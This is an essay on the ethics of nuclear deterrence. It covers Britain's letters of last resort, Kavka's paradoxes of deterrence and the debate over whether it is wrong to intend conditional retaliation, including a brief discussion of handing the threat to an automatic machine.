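# The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence and of Retaliatory Threats Held by Machines

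## What is the moral problem with a threat to retaliate?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Philosophers and theologians have argued about its morality since at least the 1960s, because the retaliation would kill very large numbers of people who had no part in the attack. The argument is hard to settle because a state whose threat works never has to carry it out.

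Suppose the threat has failed, and a surprise nuclear attack has destroyed a country's cities and killed its government. One of the country's submarines has survived at sea with its missiles. If the commander fires, the missiles will kill millions of people in the attacking country, most of whom had no say in what their leaders did, and the launch will save nobody at home.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) described a state in nearly this position and considered the reasons for and against retaliating. Retaliation would punish the leaders who ordered the attack and prevent them from dominating the surviving world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent civilians in the attacking country and elsewhere, set back the world's economic recovery immeasurably, and perhaps add enough fallout to the atmosphere to wipe out the human race. Kavka judged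 the reasons against retaliating to be conclusive.

Britain has made arrangements for this very situation. The Italian online newspaper Il Post, in *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), described them when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. Each new prime minister writes out by hand four identical letters, one for the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. Military officials bring drafts, which the prime minister may use or ignore, and a shredder for whatever is left over. The letter then lies in a safe inside another safe, and the commander opens it only if a nuclear attack has killed both the prime minister and the person appointed to take nuclear decisions in the prime minister's place. No commander has ever opened one. Scholars believe that a prime minister has four options: to order retaliation, to forbid it, to leave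 the decision to the commander, or to send the submarine to an ally for instructions. (Accounts differ on which ally. Il Post mentions the United States or Canada, Forces News the United States or Australia.)

A British prime minister can publicly defend the nuclear deterrent for years after ordering submarine commanders, in a sealed letter, not to retaliate.

### How the threat is supposed to work

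A state can try to prevent an attack in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, for instance with defences that stop the attacker's forces. Deterrence by punishment makes the attacker stand to lose more than it would gain. In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019), denial disrupts the aggressor's military forces, while punishment damages what its civilians value. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment. *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a UK government booklet of August 2026, describes the aim as making potential adversaries aware that what they would lose by attacking "would far outweigh any benefit". The state does this with a retaliatory threat, which is a declared readiness to harm an adversary if it attacks, made to prevent the attack.

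Let G be what an attacker hopes to gain, C what it would lose if the victim retaliated, and r its own estimate of the chance of retaliation. As a rough model, an attacker who reasons in these terms is deterred when r × C is greater than G. Nuclear weapons make C enormous, so even a modest r may be enough, but if r is zero, the size of C makes no difference. The value of r depends on whether the attacker thinks the victim would still be able to retaliate and whether it thinks the victim would choose to.

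The first doubt dominated the strategic debate of the 1950s. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) attacked the common belief that owning nuclear weapons was enough to deter. The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression foolish even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the enemy would fire at the bombers. He put the chance of one of them surviving at about one in a million, even if they were kept in ten separate places and sheltered against almost any blast. He argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike second, which a force has only if it can do six things: run stably and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences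 there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

The United States faced a version of this problem before it had nuclear weapons. In 1941 it stationed B-17 bombers in the Philippines, hoping to deter Japan. According to a lecture published by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the aircraft were lined up for quick take-off, which made them an attractive target, and Japan struck them first.

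The vulnerability that worried Wohlstetter faded faster than he expected. From 1960 the United States deployed Minuteman missiles on land and Polaris missiles in submarines, a force that could survive a Soviet attack and still retaliate, and The Defense Post (2024) concludes that the balance was never as delicate as he had argued. Britain relies on submarines alone and has kept at least one on patrol since April 1969. A UK government fact sheet, separate from the booklet of the same title, argues that keeping the submarines in port until a crisis would leave them more vulnerable to a pre-emptive strike, and that sending them out then could look like preparation for war.

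Even if the submarines survive an attack, the prime minister may not, and only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, concludes that the submarines must be able to fire without a specific authorisation at the time. The letters let prime ministers give or withhold the order in advance, in case they are killed.

The second doubt is about will. Strategists call a threat credible when the adversary believes that the state would carry it out, and the case of the surviving submarine raises doubts about credibility. An adversary may be sure that the submarine is out there and still wonder why its commander would kill millions of people for no benefit to anyone at home, especially if it thinks well of the commander. Kavka points out that deterrence depends only on what the adversary believes about the prospects of retaliation.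 What the commander or the prime minister actually intends matters to the adversary only so far as it can find out.

### Three prime ministers, one speech

Three prime ministers could each tell Parliament, in identical words, that the country will answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, and each could have a different intention.

One of them means the threat. She has considered the case of the surviving submarine, decided that the commander should fire, and said so in her letter. Another is bluffing. He makes the threat but intends not to carry it out, and his letter forbids retaliation. The last has not decided. She may find the question unbearable and put it off, or she may leave it to the commander's judgement.

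Unlike the other two, the sincere prime minister has a conditional intention, which is a settled intention to do something if a stated condition is met. This is more than a prediction that one will act or a thought that one might. Kavka's example is a man who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. If the neighbour stays polite, the man doesn't kill him, but he had still made up his mind to do so if insulted. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, Jeff McMahan (1985) argues that such an intention involves the same commitment as an unconditional one, since only circumstances outside the man's full control keep him from acting on it.

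The prime minister's intention is odd in a way that the angry neighbour's need not be, because she forms it so that the condition for acting on it will never arise. This is a deterrent intention, and someone can hold one without any wish to carry it out, and may even dread doing so.

An adversary can't tell the three speeches apart unless something leaks, but they seem to differ morally. McMahan grants that a bluffer deceives people, but thinks it would be absurd to condemn a policy of nuclear deterrence for that, given what is at stake. The undecided prime minister is harder to excuse, because she risks carrying out the threat. The sincere one has already accepted the killing that retaliation would involve. She may also be the most likely of the three to prevent the war, if spies and leaks tend to expose the others, as the state in Kavka's example fears they would.

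### Why firing would be wrong

All this matters only if retaliation would be wrong, and that needs an argument. The usual standards for judging it come from the just-war tradition, a body of thought about when and how people may fight. Two of its rules apply to the choice of target and weapon.

Discrimination is the rule against intentionally killing noncombatants, and a punitive strike on a city plainly violates it. Proportionality is the rule that the harm done must not exceed the good the act is expected to achieve, taking probabilities into account. Most nuclear strikes on other targets are still destructive enough to violate proportionality, and a strike by the surviving submarine could be expected to achieve very little good.

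Both rules are less precise than they look. Proportionality requires comparisons that nobody knows how to make precisely, such as weighing some number of lives against the independence of some number of other people. Discrimination depends on what counts as intended. McMahan considers an army that fires short-range nuclear weapons on a European battlefield and predictably kills the civilians living nearby. Some writers hold that these deaths are part of what the army aims at when it chooses to fight with such a weapon. Others reply that the army foresaw the deaths but didn't intend them, since it would have achieved its purpose just as well if no civilians had been there. On the second view, the strike may satisfy discrimination, though it may still fail on proportionality.

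A blanket condemnation is hardest to defend in the case of a small strike on a remote military installation, which would not be meant to kill civilians and could conceivably bring a war to a tolerable end. McMahan allows that such a strike might break neither rule. The standard reply is that any use of nuclear weapons would probably escalate beyond anyone's control, so even a small strike carries a disproportionate risk. McMahan finds this plausible but doesn't think it covers every conceivable case. His stronger point is that, in nearly every realistic case, the threat of a limited strike is frightening because the strike might escalate. If a state could somehow guarantee that it would fire only one small weapon at one remote base, it would lose most of its power to deter. The example also does little to justify retaliation by the submarine commander, who has no war left to bring to a tolerable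 end.

McMahan therefore assumes that it would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways a state must threaten to use them for deterrence to work. But he cites Graham Leonard, then bishop of London, who appeared in 1982 to believe that even the intentional mass killing of innocent people with nuclear weapons could be morally acceptable in a fallen world. The problem mostly disappears for the few people who take that view.

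### Judging by results and judging by the act

Philosophers who agree that firing would be wrong can have quite different reasons, and the difference starts to matter when they judge the threat.

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best expected outcome, which they work out by weighting each possible result by its probability. In a hypothetical case, a country without a retaliatory threat runs a 10 per cent risk of an attack that would kill 50 million people, which comes to 5 million expected deaths. A sincere threat cuts the risk to 1 per cent, but if the attack still comes, retaliation kills another 50 million, so the expected deaths are 1 per cent of 100 million, or 1 million. On these figures a consequentialist should favour making the threat, but should also say, after an attack, that retaliating would kill 50 million more people for almost no benefit.

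The answer depends on the numbers. If the threat cut the risk only to 6 per cent, the expected deaths would be 6 million and the country would do better without the threat. Nobody knows the true figures, and the calculation leaves out false alarms and accidents. Consequentialists can therefore support or oppose the policy.

Absolutists hold that certain acts, such as deliberately killing the innocent, are wrong whatever the consequences of not doing them, so they rule out firing the weapons even if it would save lives. The threat is less clear, because making it does not itself kill anyone. An absolutist has to say whether intending a forbidden act is also forbidden. Many people hold a view between absolutism and judging acts only by their consequences. Kavka mentions philosophers, including Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel, who treat some moral rules as almost absolute but allow that there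 might have to be exceptions where only breaking the rule would prevent a catastrophe. Deterrence puts this middle position under great strain because nuclear war is about as clear an example of a catastrophe as there could be.

A retaliatory threat may prevent a catastrophe without harming anyone, but making it sincerely seems to require being ready to do a great wrong.

Kavka drew a set of paradoxes from that conflict and mentioned in passing an apparent way out. A defender whose threat nobody believes can hand control of it to what he called a retaliation-agent, such as a person known to be eager for revenge or a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. An adversary might gamble that a decent commander, alone at sea with nothing left to defend, would decide not to fire, but could not make that gamble against a system that launches whenever it detects an attack. The machine also seems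 to help the prime minister who cannot bring herself to intend the killing of millions. No human would have to decide anything after the attack, so perhaps no human needs to intend the killing beforehand, although somebody would still have to switch the system on, knowing what it was built to do.

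## What are Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence?

Kavka brought up machines late in his 1978 paper, after arguing that a decent defender may be unable to make a sincere threat even when it is the right thing to do. She might therefore want someone or something else to hold the threat for her. His argument has three stages, and each ends in a statement that contradicts a moral principle most people accept without thinking about it. He called these principles "bridge principles" because they connect judgements about what people do with judgements about what people are like.

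### When only a real intention will do

A state that can bluff successfully has no need to intend anything terrible. Kavka therefore had to describe a case in which a bluff would probably fail, and he called it a Special Deterrent Situation. A defender is in one if she reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. She probably has to intend, conditionally, to harm innocent people in retaliation if she is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack.
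2. This intention would very likely prevent the attack.
3. The attack and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the attack, or less.
4. If the attack came anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

The defender may be a person or a state, and the attack may be any grave offence, though Kavka's main example is a nuclear superpower facing a rival. The defender's beliefs must be true as well as reasonable, so a president who wrongly assumes that enemy spies would expose a bluff is not in a Special Deterrent Situation.

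Some invented figures show how the conditions fit together. A nuclear attack on a country would kill 100 million people, and the country's retaliation would kill another 100 million. The chance of an attack is 10 per cent if the country does not really intend to retaliate and 1 per cent if it does. Without the intention, expected deaths are 10 per cent of 100 million, or 10 million. With it, an attack would also lead to retaliation, so expected deaths are 1 per cent of 200 million, or 2 million. Forming the intention therefore reduces expected deaths by 8 million. But once an attack has come, retaliating would kill another 100 million people without saving the first 100 million.

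A believable bluff would be better still if it cut the chance of attack to the same 1 per cent. Expected deaths would then be only 1 million, because a bluffer never retaliates. On these figures, the sincere intention is better only if a bluff would leave the chance of attack above 2 per cent. This is why the definition requires that the adversary would probably see through a bluff.

The example assumes a lower chance of attack than the definition does. Read strictly, the definition describes an adversary who would probably attack if the defender did not intend to retaliate. If the chance of attack without that intention were 90 per cent, forming it would reduce expected deaths from 90 million to 2 million.

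### A rule for catastrophes

Arithmetic alone cannot make it right to form the intention, so Kavka added a moral assumption. He assumed that when a very great deal of utility is at stake, people should do what he called the most useful act, meaning the act with the highest expected utility, even if other moral considerations count against it. He meant stakes something like the difference between life and death for a very large number of people.

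Without further limits, the assumption would let a government justify a serious injustice to one person if enough other people lived more comfortably as a result. Kavka therefore limited it to cases where a great deal of harm is at stake, which excludes injustices done to gain benefits. He also required that people would probably suffer serious injustice if the agent failed to act. Many people who would refuse to wrong someone for the general comfort might do so to prevent a disaster that itself involved grave wrongs.

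His remaining restriction is meant to accommodate absolutists. The most useful act must carry at most a small risk that the agent will later do something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing innocent people. Someone who thinks such killing is always wrong can accept this, as long as she does not also forbid every act that might lead to it.

The invented country meets all three restrictions, at least on a generous reading. Millions of lives are at stake, an attack would gravely wrong its victims, and the chance that the country ends up deliberately killing innocent people is 1 per cent. But it is strange to call a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people a small risk. The restriction limits only how likely the evil act is, not how large it is. Kavka also acknowledged that some absolutists forbid more than evil acts. They may also forbid intending to do wrong, deliberately becoming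 less virtuous, or knowingly risking an inherently evil act, and any of these prohibitions would block at least some of his paradoxes.

### Right to intend, wrong to do

The first paradox is that it can be right for someone to form the intention to do something they know would be wrong.

In a Special Deterrent Situation, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, so retaliating would be wrong. But forming the intention to retaliate is probably necessary to prevent a terrible injustice and very likely to succeed, so there is only a small risk that she will actually retaliate. The rule for catastrophes therefore makes it right to form the intention.

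This contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thought most philosophers considered the principle so obvious that they rarely stated it, and he found it at least implicit in thinkers as different as Aquinas, Kant and Bentham. It fits ordinary cases well. For example, someone who intends to commit a murder has done wrong even if the intended victim dies of a heart attack first.

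Usually an intention matters because of the act it leads to, so people can safely judge the intention by the act. Kavka argued that the Wrongful Intentions Principle fails here because an intention may also have what he called autonomous effects, which occur whether or not anyone carries it out. In the invented country, the lower chance of attack saves 9 million lives in expectation (10 per cent of 100 million, less 1 per cent of 100 million). The readiness to retaliate adds 1 million expected deaths, because there is still a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people. Someone applying the principle would count only the expected deaths from retaliation.

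Like the sincere prime minister, the defender wants the intention only for its deterrent effect, and she may dread carrying it out. Kavka inferred from this that she doesn't desire evil as an end or as a means, although she accepts some risk of doing it.

Kavka added in a footnote that forming the intention might bring risks of other evil acts besides retaliation, and that forming it is right only if all of these risks together are small. The paradox still holds, because it claims only that forming such an intention is right in some cases.

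The same kind of argument can be made with other terms of approval. Lee (1985), in *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence*, gave a version about rationality, in which threatening nuclear retaliation is rational but carrying it out would not be, and yet it doesn't seem rational to threaten what it would not be rational to do. Lee wrote about threats, whereas Kavka wrote about intentions. A bluffer threatens retaliation without intending it, so an argument against one does not automatically count against the other.

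### Why a good person cannot do it

Suppose the defender accepts the argument so far and tries to form the intention to retaliate. Kavka claimed that if she is rational and morally good, it is logically impossible for her to succeed.

She knows that after an attack she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. If she does not treat those reasons as conclusive, she isn't morally good. If she does, but is still disposed to retaliate because other motives move her more strongly, she isn't rational. Either way, she is no longer both rational and morally good, as the example assumed.

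The defender could grit her teeth and promise herself that she will fire, but in Kavka's view this would only be an attempt to form the intention. He allowed that a few exceptional people might make themselves ready to act just by pledging to, but he denied that such readiness would be a rational intention. A rational intention to do something has to come from the person's view of the reasons for doing it. All of the defender's reasons are reasons for having the intention, and none would still apply after an attack.

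Kavka accepted as a complication that people sometimes act for no reason without being irrational, as when they hum a tune. But it would be irrational to intend something for no reason while recognising weighty reasons against it, and the defender recognises extremely weighty reasons against retaliating.

Kavka suggested that the paradoxes arise because a deliberately formed intention both completes the act of forming it and begins the act of carrying it out. Usually a sensible person would approve of both acts. But a small country may deter a larger one from invading if it is disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal. Its people have good reason to acquire that disposition, but very good reason not to act on it if the larger country invades.

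A vengeful person, by contrast, could easily form the intention, because she wants to punish the attackers no matter how much it harms others. So in some situations, some people can do the right thing but rational, morally good people can't.

That contradicts what Kavka called the Right-Good Principle, which holds that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. People already allow exceptions when a good person lacks information or has some ordinary human weakness. Neither exception applies to the defender, because she knows all the relevant facts and is stopped by her goodness, not by weakness.

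There are two ways to resist this stage of the argument without giving up on morality. The philosopher David Gauthier denied that retaliation must be irrational, which would remove the obstacle for a rational agent. More recently, Pustoszkin, in *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych*, does not dispute that retaliation is wrong, but argues that the leader of a deterring state intends to deter, which is a good intention and distinct from the intention to retaliate. She may pursue deterrence by intending to have the intention to retaliate, while leaving open what she would do after an attack. Pustoszkin concludes that a rational leader can adopt a policy of deterrence and remain moral.

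This describes the undecided prime minister rather well, but it doesn't seem to fit the Special Deterrent Situation, whose definition probably requires the defender to have an actual conditional intention to retaliate. If an unsettled state of mind would deter just as well, she could keep her scruples and no paradox would arise.

### A duty to become worse

The good defender now has conclusive reasons to form an intention that she can't form. She might avoid this problem by passing control of the retaliation to a retaliation-agent. Strategists had already discussed using a vengeful person or an automatic machine as the agent, and Kavka added the defender's own future self.

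If she has no vengeful general or machine to turn to, she may have to make herself willing to retaliate. To do that, she must come to give some reasons grossly mistaken weight, for instance by caring more about revenge than about the lives of innocent people. Kavka's third paradox is that it can be morally right for a rational and morally good person to try to corrupt herself.

She can't do this just by deciding to be worse. She has to start a process that will change her from outside, such as a programme of re-education, and hope that her values shift far enough. Kavka compared her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the habits of harder-working students. She could instead try to make herself irrational, so that she still recognised the reasons against retaliating but no longer followed them. Kavka thought this less likely to work, and possibly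 a form of corruption too.

The relevant principle is the Virtue Preservation Principle, that it is wrong to deliberately lose or reduce one's moral virtue. Many people give this duty special weight, since a person who gives up her virtue may stop caring about her other duties. They still allow some exceptions. A doctor may suppress her sympathy for patients in unavoidable pain so that she can treat them better, and a social worker may join a gang to reform it while expecting to pick up some of its values. Kavka argued that neither exception covers the defender. Unlike the doctor, she becomes willing to do wrong, and unlike the social worker, she corrupts herself as a means to her goal rather than as a side effect.

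Someone who doubts the earlier stages of the argument may still have to accept this conclusion, because a simpler case also leads to it. The philosopher Donald Regan pointed out to Kavka the case of a villain who credibly threatens to kill a great many hostages unless a good man corrupts himself. The rule for catastrophes applies to that case without a theory of intention.

#### Two ways of risking a killing

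Self-corruption clarifies what kind of risk the defender takes. Kavka distinguished deliberately risking killing from risking deliberately killing. A driver who speeds through traffic to get a sick passenger to hospital deliberately risks killing, because he knowingly accepts the danger of a fatal accident. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent street gang risks deliberately killing, because he knows that gang life may turn him into someone who kills on purpose.

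The defender is like the youth. If her plan goes wrong, millions will die because she, or the person she has become, chose to kill them. Someone who would forgive the driver may well not forgive her, even if the chance of a death were the same. Kavka needs absolutists to tolerate a small risk of this kind, and his premise cannot persuade those who refuse.

#### Wouldn't it be easier to bluff?

One objection is that a good person who tries to corrupt herself will very probably fail, so she might do better to bluff. Kavka replied that self-corruption could conceivably have the better chance of deterring in some cases. More importantly, she can do both, bluffing while she tries to change and continuing to bluff if she fails.

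An attempt at self-corruption could be worth making even if it would probably fail. Suppose, continuing with the invented figures, that a bluff alone would leave a 5 per cent chance of attack, or 5 million expected deaths, and that the attempt has a one in five chance of success. Expected deaths are 2 million if it succeeds and 5 million if it fails, since she would still be bluffing. The average is 4.4 million, which is 600,000 fewer than if she had only bluffed.

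The remaining reply concerns people who are already corrupt. Kavka suggested that the nuclear powers of his day might be examples, since they might already have had the intention to retaliate. Such an agent only has to decide whether to reform, rather than attempt anything difficult, and reforming would remove the intention that prevents the attack. This gives a reversed form of the paradox, in which it would be morally wrong for a rational and partly corrupt agent to try to eliminate her corruption. If the leaders of the invented country reformed and the adversary found out, expected deaths would rise from 2 million to 10 million.

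The reversed form may be more realistic. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), found deliberate self-corruption artificial. He thought people in this position would be more likely to put less effort into improving themselves, and that good and evil would be mixed in them all along.

#### Can anyone sacrifice integrity justifiably?

Thomas Nagel had given a reason to think the idea incoherent. He argued that if someone were justified in sacrificing her moral integrity for a worthy end, doing so would preserve her integrity, so she would not be sacrificing it.

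Kavka agreed that this would follow if people could lose their virtue only by acting wrongly, since the same act can't be both justified and wrong. But people can also lose it gradually, through a process they started for good reasons. The defender acts rightly when she enrols in the re-education programme, and becomes a worse person some time later. This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence, though it doesn't make her conduct more attractive.

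He tested reactions to it by imagining three people in the same position. The first refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, and he seems too concerned with his own purity. The second corrupts herself, which is admirable as a sacrifice but raises some doubt about how good she was to begin with. The third sincerely tries to corrupt himself but fails because his virtue is too ingrained. Kavka thought people would be inclined to admire the third most, even though only he fails at what he set out to do.

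### Judging the act and judging the person

Kavka traced all three paradoxes to a conflict between two kinds of moral judgement. People judge acts at least partly by their consequences, and they judge one another by motives, intentions and character. These judgements usually agree, as people expect, but in a Special Deterrent Situation the act with the best consequences makes the agent a worse person.

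Anyone willing to give up one side can avoid the conflict. An act-utilitarian, who judges every act by its results, can accept the paradoxes as surprising truths and drop the bridge principles. Someone who thinks that only character and the state of the will matter morally can reject the paradoxes, even if that means failing to prevent the attack. Rule-utilitarians, who judge acts by generally useful rules, face the paradoxes again if they include the rule for catastrophes. If they leave it out, they ignore consequences in the cases where consequences matter most. Kavka thought the first two views too one-sided to capture what most people believe, and in 1978 he saw no fully satisfactory solution.

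Lewis was less troubled. He agreed that it could be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil, and he saw no contradiction, since forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. The case of a person who does both seemed harder at first. If a country's safety really depended on its missile crews being ready for useless massacre, the crews would be its benefactors and also, in his word, "fiends". Lewis accepted that they would be both, and replied that only a judge at the Last Judgement would need a single verdict on them. This answer works well enough for an observer, but it gives less help to a defender who has to decide whether to become such a person.

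### How many real cases are there?

Kavka expected few real Special Deterrent Situations, because a defender can usually try a promising bluff, and one who can probably bluff successfully is not in such a situation. A bluff may fail if the defender is a poor liar, if the adversary is shrewd and knows the defender well, or if a group must decide together. Writers on strategy often claimed that nuclear deterrence needs a real intention to retaliate, and if they were right, the paradoxes might apply to the superpowers. Kavka thought the paradoxes would matter in theory even if those writers were wrong, because they would show that some accepted moral principles hold only as long as certain possible situations never arise.

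Seager (1984), in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?*, granted that deterrence in general might involve paradoxes and asked whether nuclear deterrence was an example. Lewis was sure that American deterrence was not. He objected mainly that nobody could know, after an attack, that retaliation could achieve only vengeance. A president would have a rough idea of where some of the bombs had gone off, but he would not know how many of his people would survive the fallout and disorder, or whether a strike on the enemy's unfired missiles might save some of them. He might therefore be right to counterattack, in which case intending to do so would not be paradoxical.

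This casts doubt on the condition that the defender would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, but some kinds of retaliation remain questionable. Uncertainty may justify a strike on missile silos that could still fire, but it gives much less justification for a strike on cities. Lewis agreed that answering an all-out salvo with another could not possibly be right, but he didn't believe that the United States intended to do so.

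Kavka reprinted the paper in his 1987 book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, with changes that brought it closer to the real world. He no longer required that the retaliation do at most about as much harm as the attack. The harms still had to be very large, but their probabilities and amounts together now had to favour having the intention by a substantial margin. If retaliation by the invented country would kill 300 million people instead of 100 million, the case would fail the original condition. It could pass the new one, since a 1 per cent chance of 400 million deaths gives 4 million expected deaths with the intention, against 10 million without it.

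The rule for catastrophes also changed. In 1978 it depended on expected utilities, which nobody can calculate reliably for nuclear war. The new version also applies without reliable figures, provided that some possible outcomes of the available acts differ enormously. This makes the argument more relevant to actual governments, but makes it harder to tell which act the rule favours. In a further chapter, Kavka proposes a way of choosing when the probabilities are unknown.

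He also decided that the paradox about intention had a solution. Three claims can't all be true: that retaliation would be wrong, that forming the intention to retaliate is permissible, and that it is always wrong to form an intention to do wrong. Kavka made an exception to the third for what he called problematic intentions, which would do harm if carried out but do more good overall because of the effects of having them. Deterrent intentions in Special Deterrent Situations are one kind, and another appears in his puzzle about a reward for intending to drink a toxin. The other two paradoxes remain. He still held that there is something morally wrong with the intention and with the character of a person who has it, and denied only that forming the intention is wrong.

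Kavka concluded that nobody knows whether the paradox applies to actual nuclear deterrence. It applies only if the benefits of deterrence outweigh its harms, the country needs it for its defence, and it works only with a real intention to retaliate immorally. But he thought this uncertainty did not matter to the charge of wrongful intention once the Wrongful Intentions Principle had an exception for Special Deterrent Situations. A state that can deter reliably without such an intention has no need to form one, and a state that needs one in a Special Deterrent Situation falls under the exception. He still had to show that deterrence does more good than harm and to answer other moral objections to it. Philosophers who allow no exceptions to the principle would already reject his answer to the charge of wrongful intention.

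## Is it wrong to intend, on a condition, what it would be wrong to do?

If Kavka was right to make an exception for deterrent intentions, he had answered what McMahan calls the most familiar, and probably the most widely accepted, moral objection to nuclear deterrence. McMahan's name for it is the Deontologist's Argument. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, and not only because of their results. The argument has three premises:

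1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a state has to threaten in order to deter.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
3. Any credible policy of nuclear deterrence involves a conditional intention to use the weapons in those ways.

It follows that nuclear deterrence is wrong even if it works perfectly and nobody ever fires a missile.

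People who resist the first premise often say that the civilian deaths would be a side effect. Michael Quinlan, a senior British defence official, admitted that such deaths were unavoidable but thought they could be morally tolerable if nobody directly intended them. Brian Wicker, in *Double Effect*, replied that this depends on how one chooses to describe the strike. He argued that any adequate description of an order to use a nuclear bomb includes intentionally killing innocent people along with the combatants.

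The second premise is the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Without it, the wrongness of a strike would not count against a deterrence policy if the strike never happened. The third premise is about how deterrence works in practice. McMahan accepts it for every actual policy, because the armed forces must select and train people who will fire when ordered to, whatever the president privately intends.

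### Luck, repentance and the start of an act

Kavka rejected the principle in the case of deterrence, but he explained why people find it so hard to doubt. Most people think that a would-be murderer whose victim dies of a heart attack first is as bad as an actual murderer, since only luck made the difference. If he had changed his mind instead, they would say that he had corrected a moral failing, which suggests that the plan was already a failing. People also find it convenient to treat an intention as the beginning of the act, so they judge it as they judge the whole act.

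Attaching a condition to a wrongful intention does not seem to make it any less wrong. Someone who has resolved to kill his neighbour at the next insult is no better a man if the neighbour never insults him.

These grounds fit a deterrent intention less well. The neighbour's good manners are a matter of luck, whereas a state that deters an attack has worked to prevent the situation in which it would fire. Luck still plays some part, because the state can't fully control what its enemy does. A man who repents of a plan to murder also makes his victim safer, but a leader in a Special Deterrent Situation who gives up her intention to retaliate may bring on the attack.

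### What exactly is wrong with the intention?

People who accept the principle disagree about why it is true, and McMahan distinguishes three accounts.

One reason to think it wrong to intend a wrongful act is that the intention makes the act more likely. This is usually true, even of conditional intentions. But an intention to retaliate may also make an attack less likely, and with it any occasion to retaliate. Someone who objects to the intention on these grounds therefore has to work out the combined effect. McMahan points out that she is then simply calculating the consequences of the whole policy, and the intention has no special place in the calculation.

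Another account is that the intention corrupts whoever has it. The philosopher Stanley Benn argued that the people who run a nuclear deterrent do violence to their own moral natures, and that the policy needs such wide public support that it corrupts the whole society. J. E. Hare and Carey Joynt made a similar point about the crews who bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They thought the crews had, in a sense, sacrificed their mental health to the general welfare. McMahan finds this bizarre, because it treats the offenders as the victims. He thinks the harm that deterrence does to Ronald Reagan or Margaret Thatcher is hardly a reason to oppose it, and that the crews' mental health is a strange concern when their bombs killed hundreds of thousands of people. He also thinks Benn exaggerated how far the corruption spreads, because only a fairly small number of people need to have the intention, and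 the rest of society can ignore the matter, as most people do.

McMahan thinks that if intending mass murder does corrupt people, the most likely explanation is that the intention is wrong in itself. Most supporters of the Deontologist's Argument have this remaining account in mind. Someone who intends an act has already committed himself to it, just as he would by doing it. Why the commitment is wrong depends on the rest of one's moral theory. Gerald Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, gives the example of a religious believer, for whom intending a forbidden act is already disobedience to God. For a follower of Kant, the intention is a willingness to act in a way that the moral law rules out, whatever happens afterwards.

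### The case for allowing no exceptions

The philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), denied that the principle was peculiar to Catholic moral theology. He borrowed an argument for it from Barrie Paskins, another writer on the ethics of war. A man who planned to beat someone up and did so has more to reproach himself with afterwards than a man whose plan failed. But for someone still deciding what to do, the act and the intention are not separate questions. If he has ruled out the beating, he has also ruled out planning it, so a further rule against intending it would add nothing.

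Kenny argued that a condition can make an intention acceptable only when it makes the act itself legitimate. An official may intend to imprison a man if a court convicts him, but not regardless of the verdict. An enemy attack doesn't make it legitimate to massacre the enemy's civilians, so adding "if attacked" doesn't make the intention any less bad.

In February 1983 The Times reported an argument close to Kavka's, which it attributed to the Catholic priest Gerard Hughes. Suppose someone has a duty to prevent certain circumstances, and can be sure of preventing them only by intending to do something immoral if they arise. Is that intention clearly immoral? Bishop B. C. Butler wrote to the paper that nobody can intend to respond to a situation he is certain will never arise. Kenny thought this reply decisive, but it seems to work only if the person is certain. The defender in Kavka's case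 believes that her intention will very probably prevent the attack, so she has enough doubt to form a real intention, and her reason for forming it is almost as strong as if she were certain.

Kenny had a better answer to the claim that a deterring state intends only to deter. The state's ultimate purpose is to keep the peace, but it has chosen a threat as the means. If the threat involves an intention to attack, that intention is part of the means, and people intend the means they choose as well as their ends. He conceded that leaders might be able to deter with something weaker than an intention, such as a willingness that keeps the option open. But he thought any argument against intending murder was equally an argument against being willing to commit it.

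He was no pacifist and regarded the military profession as honourable, even noble, so he found it horrible that the policy required a good serviceman to be willing to commit murder on a gigantic scale. He also cared about attitudes in peacetime because the leaders' earlier intentions would largely determine what happened in a nuclear war. The British war cabinet of the Second World War had time to reconsider its plans, and often did, but an American president might have to decide within the 30-minute flight of a missile.

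Kenny asked defenders of deterrence what, in their hearts, they thought they should do if it failed. If a friend answered that he would surrender, Kenny was ready to discuss risks and costs with him. He described a friend who would go ahead and fire as "a man with murder in his heart".

Paul Ramsey, an American Methodist theologian, also held that it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do, if threatening means really intending to do it. In *The Just War* (1968) he imagined a holiday weekend with no road deaths because every driver had found a baby tied to the front bumper of the car. He thought this would be no way to regulate traffic, even if it worked perfectly. Yet Ramsey defended some forms of deterrence, and *The Moral Status of Nuclear Deterrent Threats* (1985) describes his writings as perhaps the most extended and careful defence of the strategy. He thought a state could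 permissibly deter by threatening military targets whose destruction would unavoidably kill many civilians nearby.

The example of the babies is powerful, but it doesn't quite illustrate the principle, because whoever tied them there need not intend any crash, even conditionally. The scheme seems wrong because it uses the babies' danger to control other people.

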